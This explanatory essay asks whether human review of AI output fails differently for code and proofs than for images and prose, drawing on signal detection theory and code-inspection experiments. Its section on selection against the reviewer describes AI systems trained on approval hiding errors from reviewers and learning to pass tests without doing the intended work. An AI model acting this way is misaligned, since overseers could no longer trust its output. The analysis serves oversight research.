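# Does human review of AI output fail differently for code and proofs than for images and prose?

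## Exact outputs, approximate outputs and how review is measured

Human review of AI output is the checking people do before they use, publish or pass on something an AI system has made. A programmer reads a proposed code change, a mathematician works through a proof, an editor goes over an article, and an art director looks at an illustration. Regulators as well as companies rely on this checking. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening where necessary, to reduce the risks of using it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that oversight fails easily, and that a badly designed arrangement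 can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so.

That framework applies to any output, but outputs go wrong in different ways. One wrong symbol can make a program useless, while an illustration with one clumsy line may still be good. This difference probably affects the people who check them, but it is much less obvious how.

### Exact and approximate artifacts

An exact artifact is an output that counts as correct only if every part that matters is right. Programs, proofs and formal specifications, which state in logic what a system should do, are all exact artifacts. Suppose a program adds up a customer's twelve monthly payments. Many programming languages number list items from 0, so the payments are numbered 0 to 11, and the loop that adds them should run while its counter is less than 12. If the programmer types 11 instead, the loop stops one payment early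 and leaves December out of every annual total. A careless test could miss the mistake, because the total is still right for a customer who paid nothing in December.

An approximate artifact is an output whose quality varies gradually, so a small flaw usually does little harm. For example, a picture of a street in late afternoon might show one lamp post's shadow a few degrees away from where the sun would cast it. The picture is slightly worse, but it still shows the street, and many viewers will never notice the error. Turning the shadow a few degrees further would make the picture only a little worse.

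The definition of an exact artifact needs the words "that matters" because some flaws leave a program correct. A program can have an ugly layout, a poorly chosen variable name or a misspelling in a comment (a note for human readers that the computer ignores) and still be correct. Programs also have a style, which can be better or worse. Essays have exact parts, such as dates, names and citations, and a citation to a paper that does not exist is wrong however well the paragraph reads. Some pictures are exact throughout, such as a wiring diagram, which is wrong if one line goes to the wrong terminal.

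Most artifacts have both exact and approximate parts, which makes it hard to compare "code" with "prose". An experiment in which people look for wrong dates in an essay measures something close to proofreading a program, unlike one in which they look for weak paragraphs.

### Parnas on software and continuity

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had consulted for years on military software, gave an early account of why programs behave this way. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned defence against ballistic missiles, and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter. In the essay on why software is unreliable, he sorted engineering products by the mathematics that describes them (Parnas, 1985, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*).

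Engineers can describe an analog system with continuous functions. Within its normal operating range, small changes in the inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in the outputs, and in that sense the system has "no hidden surprises". An engineer can therefore design the components to stay within their range, test that they do, and rely on the mathematics for the rest. Digital systems instead move between separate states. Before computers, they had few enough states for engineers to test them all. Computer hardware has a vast number of states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits, each of which they can test exhaustively. Software also has a vast number of states, but it lacks this repetition, and engineers can't describe it with continuous functions.

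A reviewer who runs a program on the inputs 5 and 10 learns how it handles those two inputs, but needs a further argument to say anything about 7. This differs from testing a steel beam, where loading it with five tonnes and then ten also gives some evidence of how it will bear seven.

Parnas considered two remedies. Programmers can divide software into small modules and analyse each one completely, but real systems have many modules, and surprises come from their interactions. Mathematical logic can handle discontinuous functions, but the resulting expressions were often harder to understand than the program itself, and Parnas thought the field was far from handling even small systems this way. Machine-checked proof has since made his assessment of the field out of date.

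Parnas wrote about machines and their inputs, while the difference between exact and approximate artifacts concerns how edits, such as changing a symbol or moving a shadow, affect quality. His argument can reasonably be extended to edits, since changing one symbol of a program is also a small change with no guarantee of a small effect. The effect may still be small, though, and Parnas grants that some errors are unimportant and show up only on rare occasions. Continuity bears mostly on what errors do and on how little a few successful tests prove. It has much less bearing on whether a person reading the code will spot the mistake. Parnas does add that the human mind cannot fully comprehend the many conditions that arise when modules interact, but that claim needs evidence about how people read code.

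### Finding errors, paying for them, and keeping up

People who worry about AI-written code tend to conflate three questions: how many errors reviewers find, how much harm an error does if reviewers miss it, and how fast either gets worse as AI output grows. Errors that are harder to find aren't always more harmful. The lamp post's shadow is hard to notice but nearly harmless. The mistaken 11 corrupts almost every total, though a programmer who has made the same mistake before may notice it easily. Harmful errors that remain after code review therefore don't by themselves show that reviewers are worse at finding errors in code.

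A little arithmetic connects the questions. Let *N* be the number of outputs, *p* the share of them that contain an error (one each, for simplicity), *h* the detection rate, meaning the share of the errors present that reviewers find, and *c* the average cost of an error that survives. Then

surviving errors = *N* × *p* × (1 − *h*)

and the total harm is that number times *c*. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 pieces of work, 10% of them contain an error, and reviewers find 60% of the errors. Forty survive. Now a better system replaces it, one that errs half as often and produces four times as much. If the reviewers somehow keep up and still find 60%, then 80 errors survive. If the errors that remain are subtler and the detection rate drops to 40%, the number is 120. Yet the share of all work that contains a surviving error has gone from 4% to 3%. Whether review has got worse depends on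 whether one counts errors or rates, and for exact artifacts, where a single surviving error may be costly, the count can matter more.

As AI outputs get longer, a reviewer has more to keep in mind at once, and as they get more numerous, the reviewer has less time for each. More skilled outputs may be beyond what the reviewer knows. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes two separate strains on supervision, one when an AI agent works faster than a person can review and the other when it works outside the reviewer's expertise. Hiring more reviewers helps with speed but does little about expertise if nobody has enough of it.

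Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it that roughly match this split. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training AI models. Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the problem of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant ...". The term also covers methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well unaided. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for and against a claim while a person judges the arguments. Another method trains a model to score the intermediate steps of the work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that results on mathematical reasoning favour scoring steps when someone can verify each step's answer locally, and that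 open-ended work often has no such answers. If this holds outside mathematics, it would be an advantage for exact artifacts.

Most of this work is about skill. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such methods in production. It also reports no known literature on how human reviewers could keep up with large volumes of AI output, for instance when AI systems doing AI research produce code and experiments faster than people can read them.

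### Detection rate, false alarm rate and d′

A detection rate alone is a poor measure of a reviewer, because someone who flags everything finds every error. The standard remedy comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception and have since applied to areas such as medical diagnosis and factory inspection. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the method. The reviewer sees a series of items, some flawed and some sound, and judges whether each one is flawed. Every item gives some impression of wrongness. This impression is stronger on average for flawed items, but some sound items seem more wrong than some flawed ones. The reviewer flags an item if the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion.

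Two numbers then describe the performance completely: the detection rate (the "hit rate" in that literature) and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Lowering the criterion raises both. The only way to find more errors with fewer false alarms is to tell flawed items from sound ones better, and the measure of that ability is sensitivity, or d′ (read "d-prime"). It is the distance between the average impression that flawed items make and the average that sound items make, in standard deviations. In practice

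d′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell flawed from sound at all.

Consider two reviewers who each see 100 flawed items and 100 sound ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Sound items flagged | 10 | 40 |
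| *z* of detection rate | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| *z* of false alarm rate | −1.28 | −0.25 |
| d′ | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |

B finds more errors but is worse at telling flawed items from sound ones. If A flagged items readily enough to find 80 of the flawed ones, it would wrongly flag only about 24 of the sound ones, compared with B's 40. A study that reported only detection rates would wrongly rank B above A.

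B may still be the better person to hire. B catches 20 more errors than A and raises 30 more false alarms, which is well worth it when a missed error would do serious harm. But the tradeoff depends on how common errors are. If only 100 of 10,000 items are flawed, B still catches 20 more errors than A but raises 2,970 more false alarms. This is one way that better AI makes review harder without any change in the reviewer. As errors become rarer, more attention is wasted on false alarms for each additional error caught.

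The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in how readily they flag items. Remedies for this would fail if the inspectors were instead losing their ability to tell good items from bad.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, is ambiguous in much the same way. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of a possible tendency to rely, or over-rely, automatically on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the legal definition simplifies decades of research in which technical, psychological and social causes interact.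 In signal detection terms, a reviewer who trusts the machine may raise the criterion and so flag less of everything, or may read less closely and so lose sensitivity. A warning to be more suspicious might correct the criterion, but it would not by itself improve sensitivity.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove in a real workplace because often nobody can establish what the right decision would have been. Experimenters get around this by seeding the material with errors they can count.

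d′ has limits of its own. It is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from flawed and from sound items both follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect. A simple yes-or-no task cannot test either assumption. For code there is a further difficulty. In a study of pictures, each picture is an item, and counting the sound ones is easy. A program of 300 lines with five seeded errors contains no obvious number of sound items. It could be 295 lines, or all the places where a competent programmer might have slipped, and the false alarm rate changes with the choice. A detection rate of 60% on code and one of 60% on pictures may therefore have very little to do with each other, quite apart from whether the planted errors were equally hard to see.

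### The claim about checking by eye

A common view is that people can check a picture at a glance but have to read code. Much of its popularity comes from *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk that Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, gave at AI Startup School in June 2025. Karpathy (2025) described a division of labour in which AI generates and people verify, and he wanted people to be able to verify faster. He said that reading text is effortful, while looking at things is "a highway to your brain". He also said that he is still the bottleneck when an AI system gives him a 1,000-line change, because he has to make sure that it introduces no bugs or security problems.

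Karpathy was arguing for graphical interfaces. One of his examples in the talk was a display that shows code changes in red and green, so he was recommending visual aids for checking code too. He makes the point more sharply in a post on X, quoted at length in Vukutu's blog entry *Doing and thinking*. He calls images "by far the easiest" output to judge, and says teams that build image generators can lay out giant grids of results and compare them. Text is much harder, he says, because people have to read it, and code in particular also requires reasoning. Audio may be harder still, since nobody can skim it.

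In the grid example, people choose the better of two pictures, which is a different task from finding what is wrong with one. A viewer can rightly prefer a picture without noticing that a lamp post's shadow is off. Karpathy's ranking is plausible as an observation about how much effort it takes to form an overall judgement, but it isn't evidence about how often reviewers detect errors.

Others classify code the opposite way. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI succeeded first where people can verify its outputs in seconds, as with "chat, images, short bursts of code". As AI takes on longer tasks with higher stakes, they argue, checking becomes the scarce resource. Murray's summary of the paper for MIT's business school, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, omits the word "short" and lists writing code among the outputs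 that are quick to check. Yet it opens with companies shipping code that nobody has managed to review in full, an apparent contradiction mostly explained by the length of the code.

The rest of the difference depends on what the checker does. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that any layperson can quickly verify that a website works, though a team of engineers took years to build it, whereas checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei acknowledges that reading code is tedious. The quick check is using the program or running tests that someone prepared beforehand.

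Using a program is a fast way to learn that it does something. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Wang's (2025) notes on a 2025 talk, includes the line "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", meaning that a demonstration needs one case to work and a product needs all of them. The layperson clicking through Wei's website will find the button that does nothing. But the annual total with December missing looks like any other number, so the layperson would have to add up the payments to catch the error.

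## Theoretical reasons to expect a difference, and reasons to doubt it

The simplest reason to expect human review to work worse for code and proofs than for images and prose is that a single mistake can make a program or proof wrong, and longer ones have more places for a mistake. But because code and proofs are exact, machines can do some of the checking, and some problems with human review affect code and images alike.

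### How surviving errors add up

The earlier formula for errors that survive across many outputs also works for the parts of a single one, such as the lines of a program or the steps of a proof. If an artifact has *n* parts, each part contains an error that matters with probability *q*, and reviewers with detection rate *h* fix every error they find, then the expected number of surviving errors is

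*nq*(1 − *h*)

A single part is still wrong after review with probability *q*(1 − *h*). If the parts are independent of one another, the chance that all of them are sound, as an exact artifact requires, is

(1 − *q*(1 − *h*))ⁿ

With an error in 2% of the parts (*q* = 0.02), the formulas give these results.

| Parts | Detection rate | Expected surviving errors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
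| 200 | 60% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 200 | 90% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 2 | 13.5% |

When a reviewer who finds 90% of errors passes the shorter program, it is free of errors 67% of the time. When the same reviewer passes the longer program, which has 1,000 parts, it usually still contains an error. The reviewer would have to find 98% of the errors in the longer program to be right 67% of the time.

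Suppose the same reviewer checks an illustrated essay with 200 parts, the same error rate and the same 60% detection rate, and each surviving flaw takes away 0.5% of the essay's value. On average 1.6 flaws survive, for a loss of 0.8%. Raising the detection rate to 90% would cut the loss to 0.2%, an improvement few readers would notice. The same increase in detection would more than triple the program's chance of being correct. Length also matters less for the essay than for the program. With 60% detection, an essay of 1,000 parts would have eight surviving flaws on average, but each would spoil a smaller share of the whole, so the proportional loss may not grow.

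The reviewer is equally good at finding errors in both cases, so the compounding argument is about the consequences of missed errors and gives no reason to think that people miss more of them in code. It also doesn't imply that review must get worse as AI improves. If a new system makes half as many errors per line and writes programs twice as long, *nq* doesn't change.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies this arithmetic to production. The model is named after the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It treats production as a series of tasks and defines a worker's skill as the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after their task. Multiplying these shares gives the product's expected value as a fraction of its maximum. A skill of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless or a certain loss of 5%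 of its value. Firms in the model treat these alike because they care only about averages. But the difference matters to someone relying on a single program. If it is certain to be slightly slow, that is only a nuisance, but if it has a 5% chance of giving wrong totals, they have to check it every time.

Kremer also notes that garments with slight imperfections sell at half price, so small flaws can greatly reduce the value of approximate artifacts too. In a version of the model where tasks are done in sequence, the most skilled workers end up at the last stages, where review usually happens, because a mistake there destroys more finished work than an earlier one would.

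### Where independence fails

The chance that no errors survive depends on whether the parts are independent, though the expected number of surviving errors does not. Suppose a 200-part program has 1.6 surviving errors on average, but they come in batches of eight because the programmer repeats a misunderstanding. Then about four programs in five have no surviving errors, compared with one in five if the parts were independent, and the rest have at least eight.

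AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, seem to make errors that spread. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original fault typically entered less than a fifth of the way into the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

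Differences in difficulty between programs have a similar effect. If half of the programs have no errors and the other half have twice the usual rate, and reviewers catch 60% of errors, an average of 1.6 errors per program still remain, but the chance that a program has none left rises from 20% to 52%.

This complicates a debate about how AI agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed data from METR, a research organisation that measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. The results fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. On that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. Tasks it completes 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it completes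 half the time.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on. A falling rate would give agents a better chance of completing very long tasks than he had thought. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the same curves can arise when every task has a constant or even rising failure rate, if some tasks are harder than others. Ord had raised a form of this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

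Zhao also ran four experiments, testing two AI models on a short version of a task and a version with twice as many steps. Each time, the models were less accurate on the shared steps in the longer version. Much of this drop came from the longer lists in its prompt. If the parts of a program likewise become harder to get right inside a bigger program, compounding is worse than the formula suggests.

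Reviewers' misses aren't independent either, even when the reviewers work separately. If they were, two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors would both miss only 16%. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that this calculation is always too optimistic when the same kind of check is repeated and some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and a reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. Two such reviewers both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. Five reviewers still miss more than 8%, compared with the 1% that independence would imply.

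The remedy is to add a different kind of check. If a second method misses 70% of the errors that are easy for the reviewer and only 10% of the hard ones, the two together miss 7%, which is less than if their misses were independent. Littlewood and colleagues caution that finding the most faults may not make a program the most reliable, since some faults cause far more failures than others.

Separate authors can also share blind spots. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later experiments replicated the result with varying percentages, according to *reliability via n version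 programming* (2026). Catalini and colleagues similarly warn that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because the two may have the same blind spots.

### Checks that machines can do

The compounding argument does not account for the main advantage of exact artifacts such as code and proofs, which is that machines can apply some of the definite rules that determine whether they are correct.

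A type checker would accept the earlier program that leaves December out of the annual total. Type checkers examine a program before it runs and reject operations on the wrong kind of data, such as adding a name to a number, but 11 and 12 are both numbers. A careful test would catch the mistake. A formal specification could state that the result equals the sum of all twelve payments, and a proof assistant would then reject any proof that the faulty loop meets it.

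Wei calls the difference in effort between solving a problem and checking the answer the "asymmetry of verification". A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, and checking someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. A new diet can be proposed in seconds but takes years to test. The asymmetry therefore varies a lot even among exact artifacts, but people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition answer trivial to check, and tests prepared in advance do much the same for a program.

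This matters most when there is a lot of output. The software researcher Monperrus argues that human review fails whenever the producer works at machine speed, for code and research papers alike, and that the checker should therefore be a machine. For code, the checker can be a set of tests that someone writes once and that works just as well on the ten-thousandth program. Most of a research paper would have to be checked by another AI model, which would miss some kinds of error itself.

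Some answers also come with a certificate, extra information that makes them quick to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, gives examples. A computer can verify the factors of an enormous number in a split second by multiplying them, though finding them may be practically impossible. Programs for certain optimisation problems can output a certificate that no better solution exists. It is usually harder to certify that something, such as a bug in a program, doesn't exist at all.

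Illustrations and essays mostly lack such aids. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that in these areas the checker judges quality only roughly, so choosing the outputs it prefers raises average quality but doesn't guarantee the quality of any one output. For an approximate artifact, though, higher average quality is most of what people want. The paper also argues informally that creative work is especially easy to judge compared with producing it, because the producer has to find something both good and new. If that is right, the gap in difficulty between producing and judging is not necessarily bigger for exact artifacts, even though they have better automatic checks.

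Automatic checks can easily outweigh compounding. Suppose tests remove 90% of the errors in the 200-part program before review. If the reviewer still detects 60% of the remaining errors, the chance that none survives rises from 20% to 85%. The detection rate will probably drop, since the tests have removed the easier errors. Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, called this the pesticide paradox, in which each method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler ones that it can't find. But even if the detection rate halves to 30%, the chance that the program is free of errors is 76%, almost four times what it was without the tests.

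Machines can't check whether people asked for the right thing. *Automation and Validation*, another post on Cook's blog, says that someone is far more likely to prove the wrong statement than to be misled by a bug in the proof assistant. It describes collision-avoidance software whose formal guarantee covered only objects flying at constant velocity at exactly the same altitude. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even with perfect automatic checking, people still have to do the work of specifying what they want.

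This moves human review from the program to the specification, which helps if the specification is much shorter. A ten-part specification with the same error and detection rates as the 200-part program has a 92% chance of being right after review. That assumes errors in specifications are no more common and no harder to see than errors in code, and there is little reason to take either for granted.

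### Whether checking is easier than making

The argument from machine checking rests on a more general belief that checking an answer is easier than finding one. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, rejects this belief. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he compares his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano expects AI to go well mostly because people will be able to delegate the work of AI safety to AI.

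As evidence, Wentworth points to the things in his house. He expects that if he researched his keyboard, chair or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, a desk that holds the screen at a bad angle gives him a sore neck hours later, and he has to think to work out why. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so the flaws don't affect sales, and manufacturers have no incentive to fix them.

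Wentworth also objects to the argument from complexity theory. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth replies that this only concerns problems for which checking is already easy. Choosing the best refrigerator isn't one of them, because he can't write down what would make it the best for him. Even with a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values, which is again the problem of the wrong specification.

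Several people who replied to Wentworth thought he had attacked the claim that checking is easy, when the usual claim is that checking is easier than making. One wrote that hidden flaws in a refrigerator hardly matter unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. That seems right as far as it goes, since people benefit from buying refrigerators that they couldn't build and can't fully inspect.

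But Wentworth answered that, for AI risk, a single property that is both essential to survival and hard to verify is enough to block delegation. His household examples are approximate artifacts, where a hidden flaw causes some discomfort or wastes some money, but his conclusion is about something closer to an exact artifact, where a single failure is fatal. In that case, it helps little that checking is easier than producing the work. Finding 90% of the errors in a 1,000-part program may take far less effort than writing it, but the program will still usually be wrong.

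Another reply to the pessimistic view is that hard cases mostly arise when the producer is hostile or careless. A reviewer who can't follow a program doesn't have to decide whether it is correct, because they can send it back and ask for a simpler version or an explanation of why it works. A competent and honest producer can usually provide one. The same goes for an essay with an obscure argument.

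Sending work back helps when the work is confusing, but it helps less when the work looks clear and is wrong, because the reviewer has no reason to return it. The reviewer also has to search all of the work to find a flaw that a producer has deliberately hidden in one place.

Still, confirming a flaw that someone else has found is much easier than finding it. If a critic says that the program ignores December, the reviewer can enter a payment for December and check the total. This helps more with code and proofs than with prose, because a critic who says that an essay's third paragraph is weak may only start an argument. Proof systems in computer science take this idea further. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) explains that they let a powerful but untrusted prover convince a weak verifier that the result of a hard computation is correct. Debate between AI systems borrows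 from these proof systems. However, correcting every reported flaw doesn't prove that no others remain.

Some direct evidence comes from mathematics, though it concerns AI checkers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three AI models solve difficult problems and then check their own solutions step by step, with human annotators deciding which steps were right. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had produced correctly. The paper presents this as encouraging, but a checker that approved every step would be right about every correct step and wrong about every incorrect one, so its score would equal the model's score for producing the steps. The result therefore shows that the models checked better than if they had approved every step, but not that they could be relied on to find errors.

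### What the halting problem shows

The halting problem is an extreme case in which making is easier than checking. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to other properties of what programs do. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of Rice's result for tools that look for true statements about programs and tools that check statements people supply.

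Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's result to argue that nobody can ensure that a superintelligent AI is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, disagrees, observing that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Programmers can also design code to be easier to verify.

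The halting problem means that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. People can still check particular programs, such as a loop that adds up twelve payments and stops when its counter reaches 12. The halting problem would be a serious obstacle for a reviewer who had to give a correct verdict on every program an AI system might submit. A reviewer who can reject programs without knowing whether they work only needs to recognise enough of the correct ones. None of this is evidence about whether people miss more errors in code than in essays.

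### Selection against the reviewer

The right to send work back is only useful if the reviewer notices that something is wrong. Training can make this less likely, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding outputs that people approve. This tends to remove errors that reviewers notice, because those lower the reward, but not errors that reviewers can't see.

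Suppose a system's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers can see 60. Training then removes 54 of the visible errors and none of the others. Reviewers now find 6 of the remaining 46, so their detection rate has fallen from 60% to 13% even though they are no worse at their job. The work has improved a great deal, but 40 errors survive review, as before. If training also rewards the system for turning some visible errors into invisible ones, for instance by writing more confidently, more than 40 survive. Experimenters have looked for this effect by training language models on human approval.

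Wentworth's refrigerator example shows the same process in a market, with buyers in place of reviewers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes the process more formally. A good verifier should be accurate, quick and easy to run, and robust to optimisation, meaning that a system trained to get its approval can't systematically do so with false claims. The paper finds such verifiers only where formal rules determine whether an output is correct, as with proof-checking software, running programs and games, while human raters and AI judges fail under enough optimisation pressure.

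Imperfect judges can still be useful. In the paper's simulation, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality was used to select the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates, which gave about half the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which further optimisation against an AI judge first improved true quality and then reduced it, while the judge's scores kept rising.

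Training an AI system on people's judgments of its output favors flaws that people miss, whether they are reviewing code, essays or pictures. For code and proofs, developers can train on test results or machine-checked proofs instead. But tests have gaps, and a system can learn to pass them without doing what people wanted. A machine-checked proof leaves less room for this, though the specification may still be wrong.

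The bigger difference is in how much unseen errors matter. A picture is good for most purposes if no viewer can find a fault in it, because it mostly needs to look right. But even when no reviewer can find a fault in an essay or a program, the essay may still give a false date and the program may still leave out December. In this respect, factual prose is more like code than like pictures.

### What each argument predicts

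The halting problem makes no prediction about human reviewers, so it isn't in the table.

| Argument | Do people miss a larger share of errors in exact artifacts? | Do missed errors cost more there? | What happens as AI output grows and improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | No prediction | Yes, because one can ruin the whole | Worse if length grows faster than the error rate falls |
| Machine checking | Possibly, because machines remove the easy errors first | No prediction, but fewer errors survive | Better, if the tests and specifications are right |
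| Hidden flaws (Wentworth) | No, they are common everywhere | Yes, where a single flaw is fatal | Worse where people don't know what to look for |
| Sending work back | No, if producers are honest and careful | No prediction | Stable while reviewers can tell when work is unclear |
| Selection against the reviewer | No, if people judge both kinds by eye | Yes compared with pictures, less so compared with factual prose | Detection rate falls, even if the work gets better |

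## Experiments on finding errors in human-written code and spreadsheets

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were to find. Company records can't supply that number, because nobody can count the errors that every reviewer missed. Experimenters get it by seeding, which means deliberately adding errors to a working program and keeping a list of them. They might change a 12 to an 11 in one loop and delete a check for empty input somewhere else. Participants receive the program, usually with a description of what it should do, and report whatever looks wrong. Some experimenters instead use natural errors, which a programmer made by accident and somebody later found.

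Most of these experiments report detection rates but not false alarm rates, so they are much better evidence of how many errors people miss in code than of how well people tell good code from bad.

### Reading code and running it

In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, Myers (1978) gave 59 experienced data-processing professionals a 63-statement program that arranged text into lines and contained 15 errors. According to Lott and Rombach's 1996 survey of four such experiments, 32 people ran the program on inputs of their own choosing, half of them with the code in front of them, and the other 27 read the code in teams of three. No method found significantly more errors than the others, and on average participants found only a third of the errors. The testers had no time limit and stopped when they believed they had found everything. They mostly tried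 ordinary inputs and overlooked many wrong results in the program's output.

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a larger experiment with 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. They used four programs of 145 to 365 lines, containing 34 errors between them, most of which were natural. Each participant worked on three programs and used a different method on each:

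- choosing inputs from the specification and running the program on them
- choosing inputs from the code so that every statement would run, and looking at the specification only afterwards
- reading the code without running it, writing down what each small piece did, combining these notes into an account of the whole program, and comparing that account with the specification

On average, participants found half of the errors. Among the professionals, those who read the code found 5.1 errors per program, compared with 4.5 for those who tested from the specification and 3.3 for those who tested from the code. Reading took no longer than testing. Among the students, though, reading was no better than testing from the specification.

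In other experiments, reading has done worse than testing. In a 1976 experiment by Hetzel, which Lott and Rombach also describe, 39 students and professionals found fewer errors by reading code than by testing it. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (2012), repeated the comparison eight times with students at four sites. Testing again did better, and how well reading worked varied greatly from program to program.

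The choice of program can matter more than the method. These are the results for Basili and Selby's professionals, averaged over all three methods.

| Program | Lines | Errors | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for handling lists | 147 | 7 | 5.2 | 75% |
| Text formatter | 169 | 9 | 4.2 | 47% |
| Database of references | 365 | 12 | 3.4 | 28% |

No single detection rate therefore applies to all code. The same people, with the same training, found three quarters of the errors in one small program and just over a quarter in another. Any comparison between code and essays would have to account for this variation within code.

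Running a program was also a weaker check than it seems. The inputs that testers chose exposed 68% of the errors by making the program visibly do something wrong. The testers noticed only 70% of those errors, even though they were programmers looking for failures with the specification in hand. This counts against the earlier argument that software is easy to check because anybody can see whether it works.

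The professionals thought they had found 75% of the errors but had found 50%. People who read the code estimated their results most accurately. The estimates of people who tested from the specification were unrelated to their results.

### Spreadsheets and second readers

A spreadsheet is a program made of formulas, and one wrong formula can make every total that depends on it wrong. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) seeded a spreadsheet with eight errors and had 60 undergraduates inspect it, taking care to keep them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then inspected it again in 20 groups of three, and the groups reported 83%.

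The improvement came entirely from pooling the errors that members had found alone. No group found a new error, and one left out an error that a member had reported earlier. Myers had seen something similar with code. His best results, counting both errors found and cost, came from pairs who tested separately and then combined their findings.

Pooling helped less than it would have if the students had missed errors independently. Three people who each miss 37% of errors would then all miss only 5%, so the groups should have found about 95%. They found 83%, probably because some errors were hard for everybody, as Littlewood and colleagues' mathematics predicts. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) reports a similar shortfall in a code experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono, where individuals found 23% of the seeded errors and teams of three found 44%, compared with the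 54% that independence would give. Even so, Panko's groups gained most on the errors that individuals found hardest.

How companies organise an inspection may matter less than who reads what. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) compared several inspection set-ups among professionals building a commercial product and found no significant differences in the number of defects they caught.

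*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that one person inspecting software usually finds 20% to 40% of the errors, and that the average detection rate across nine spreadsheet experiments was 60%. The range for software looks too low. Panko cites Basili and Selby in support of it, but the code readers in their experiment found 54% of the errors.

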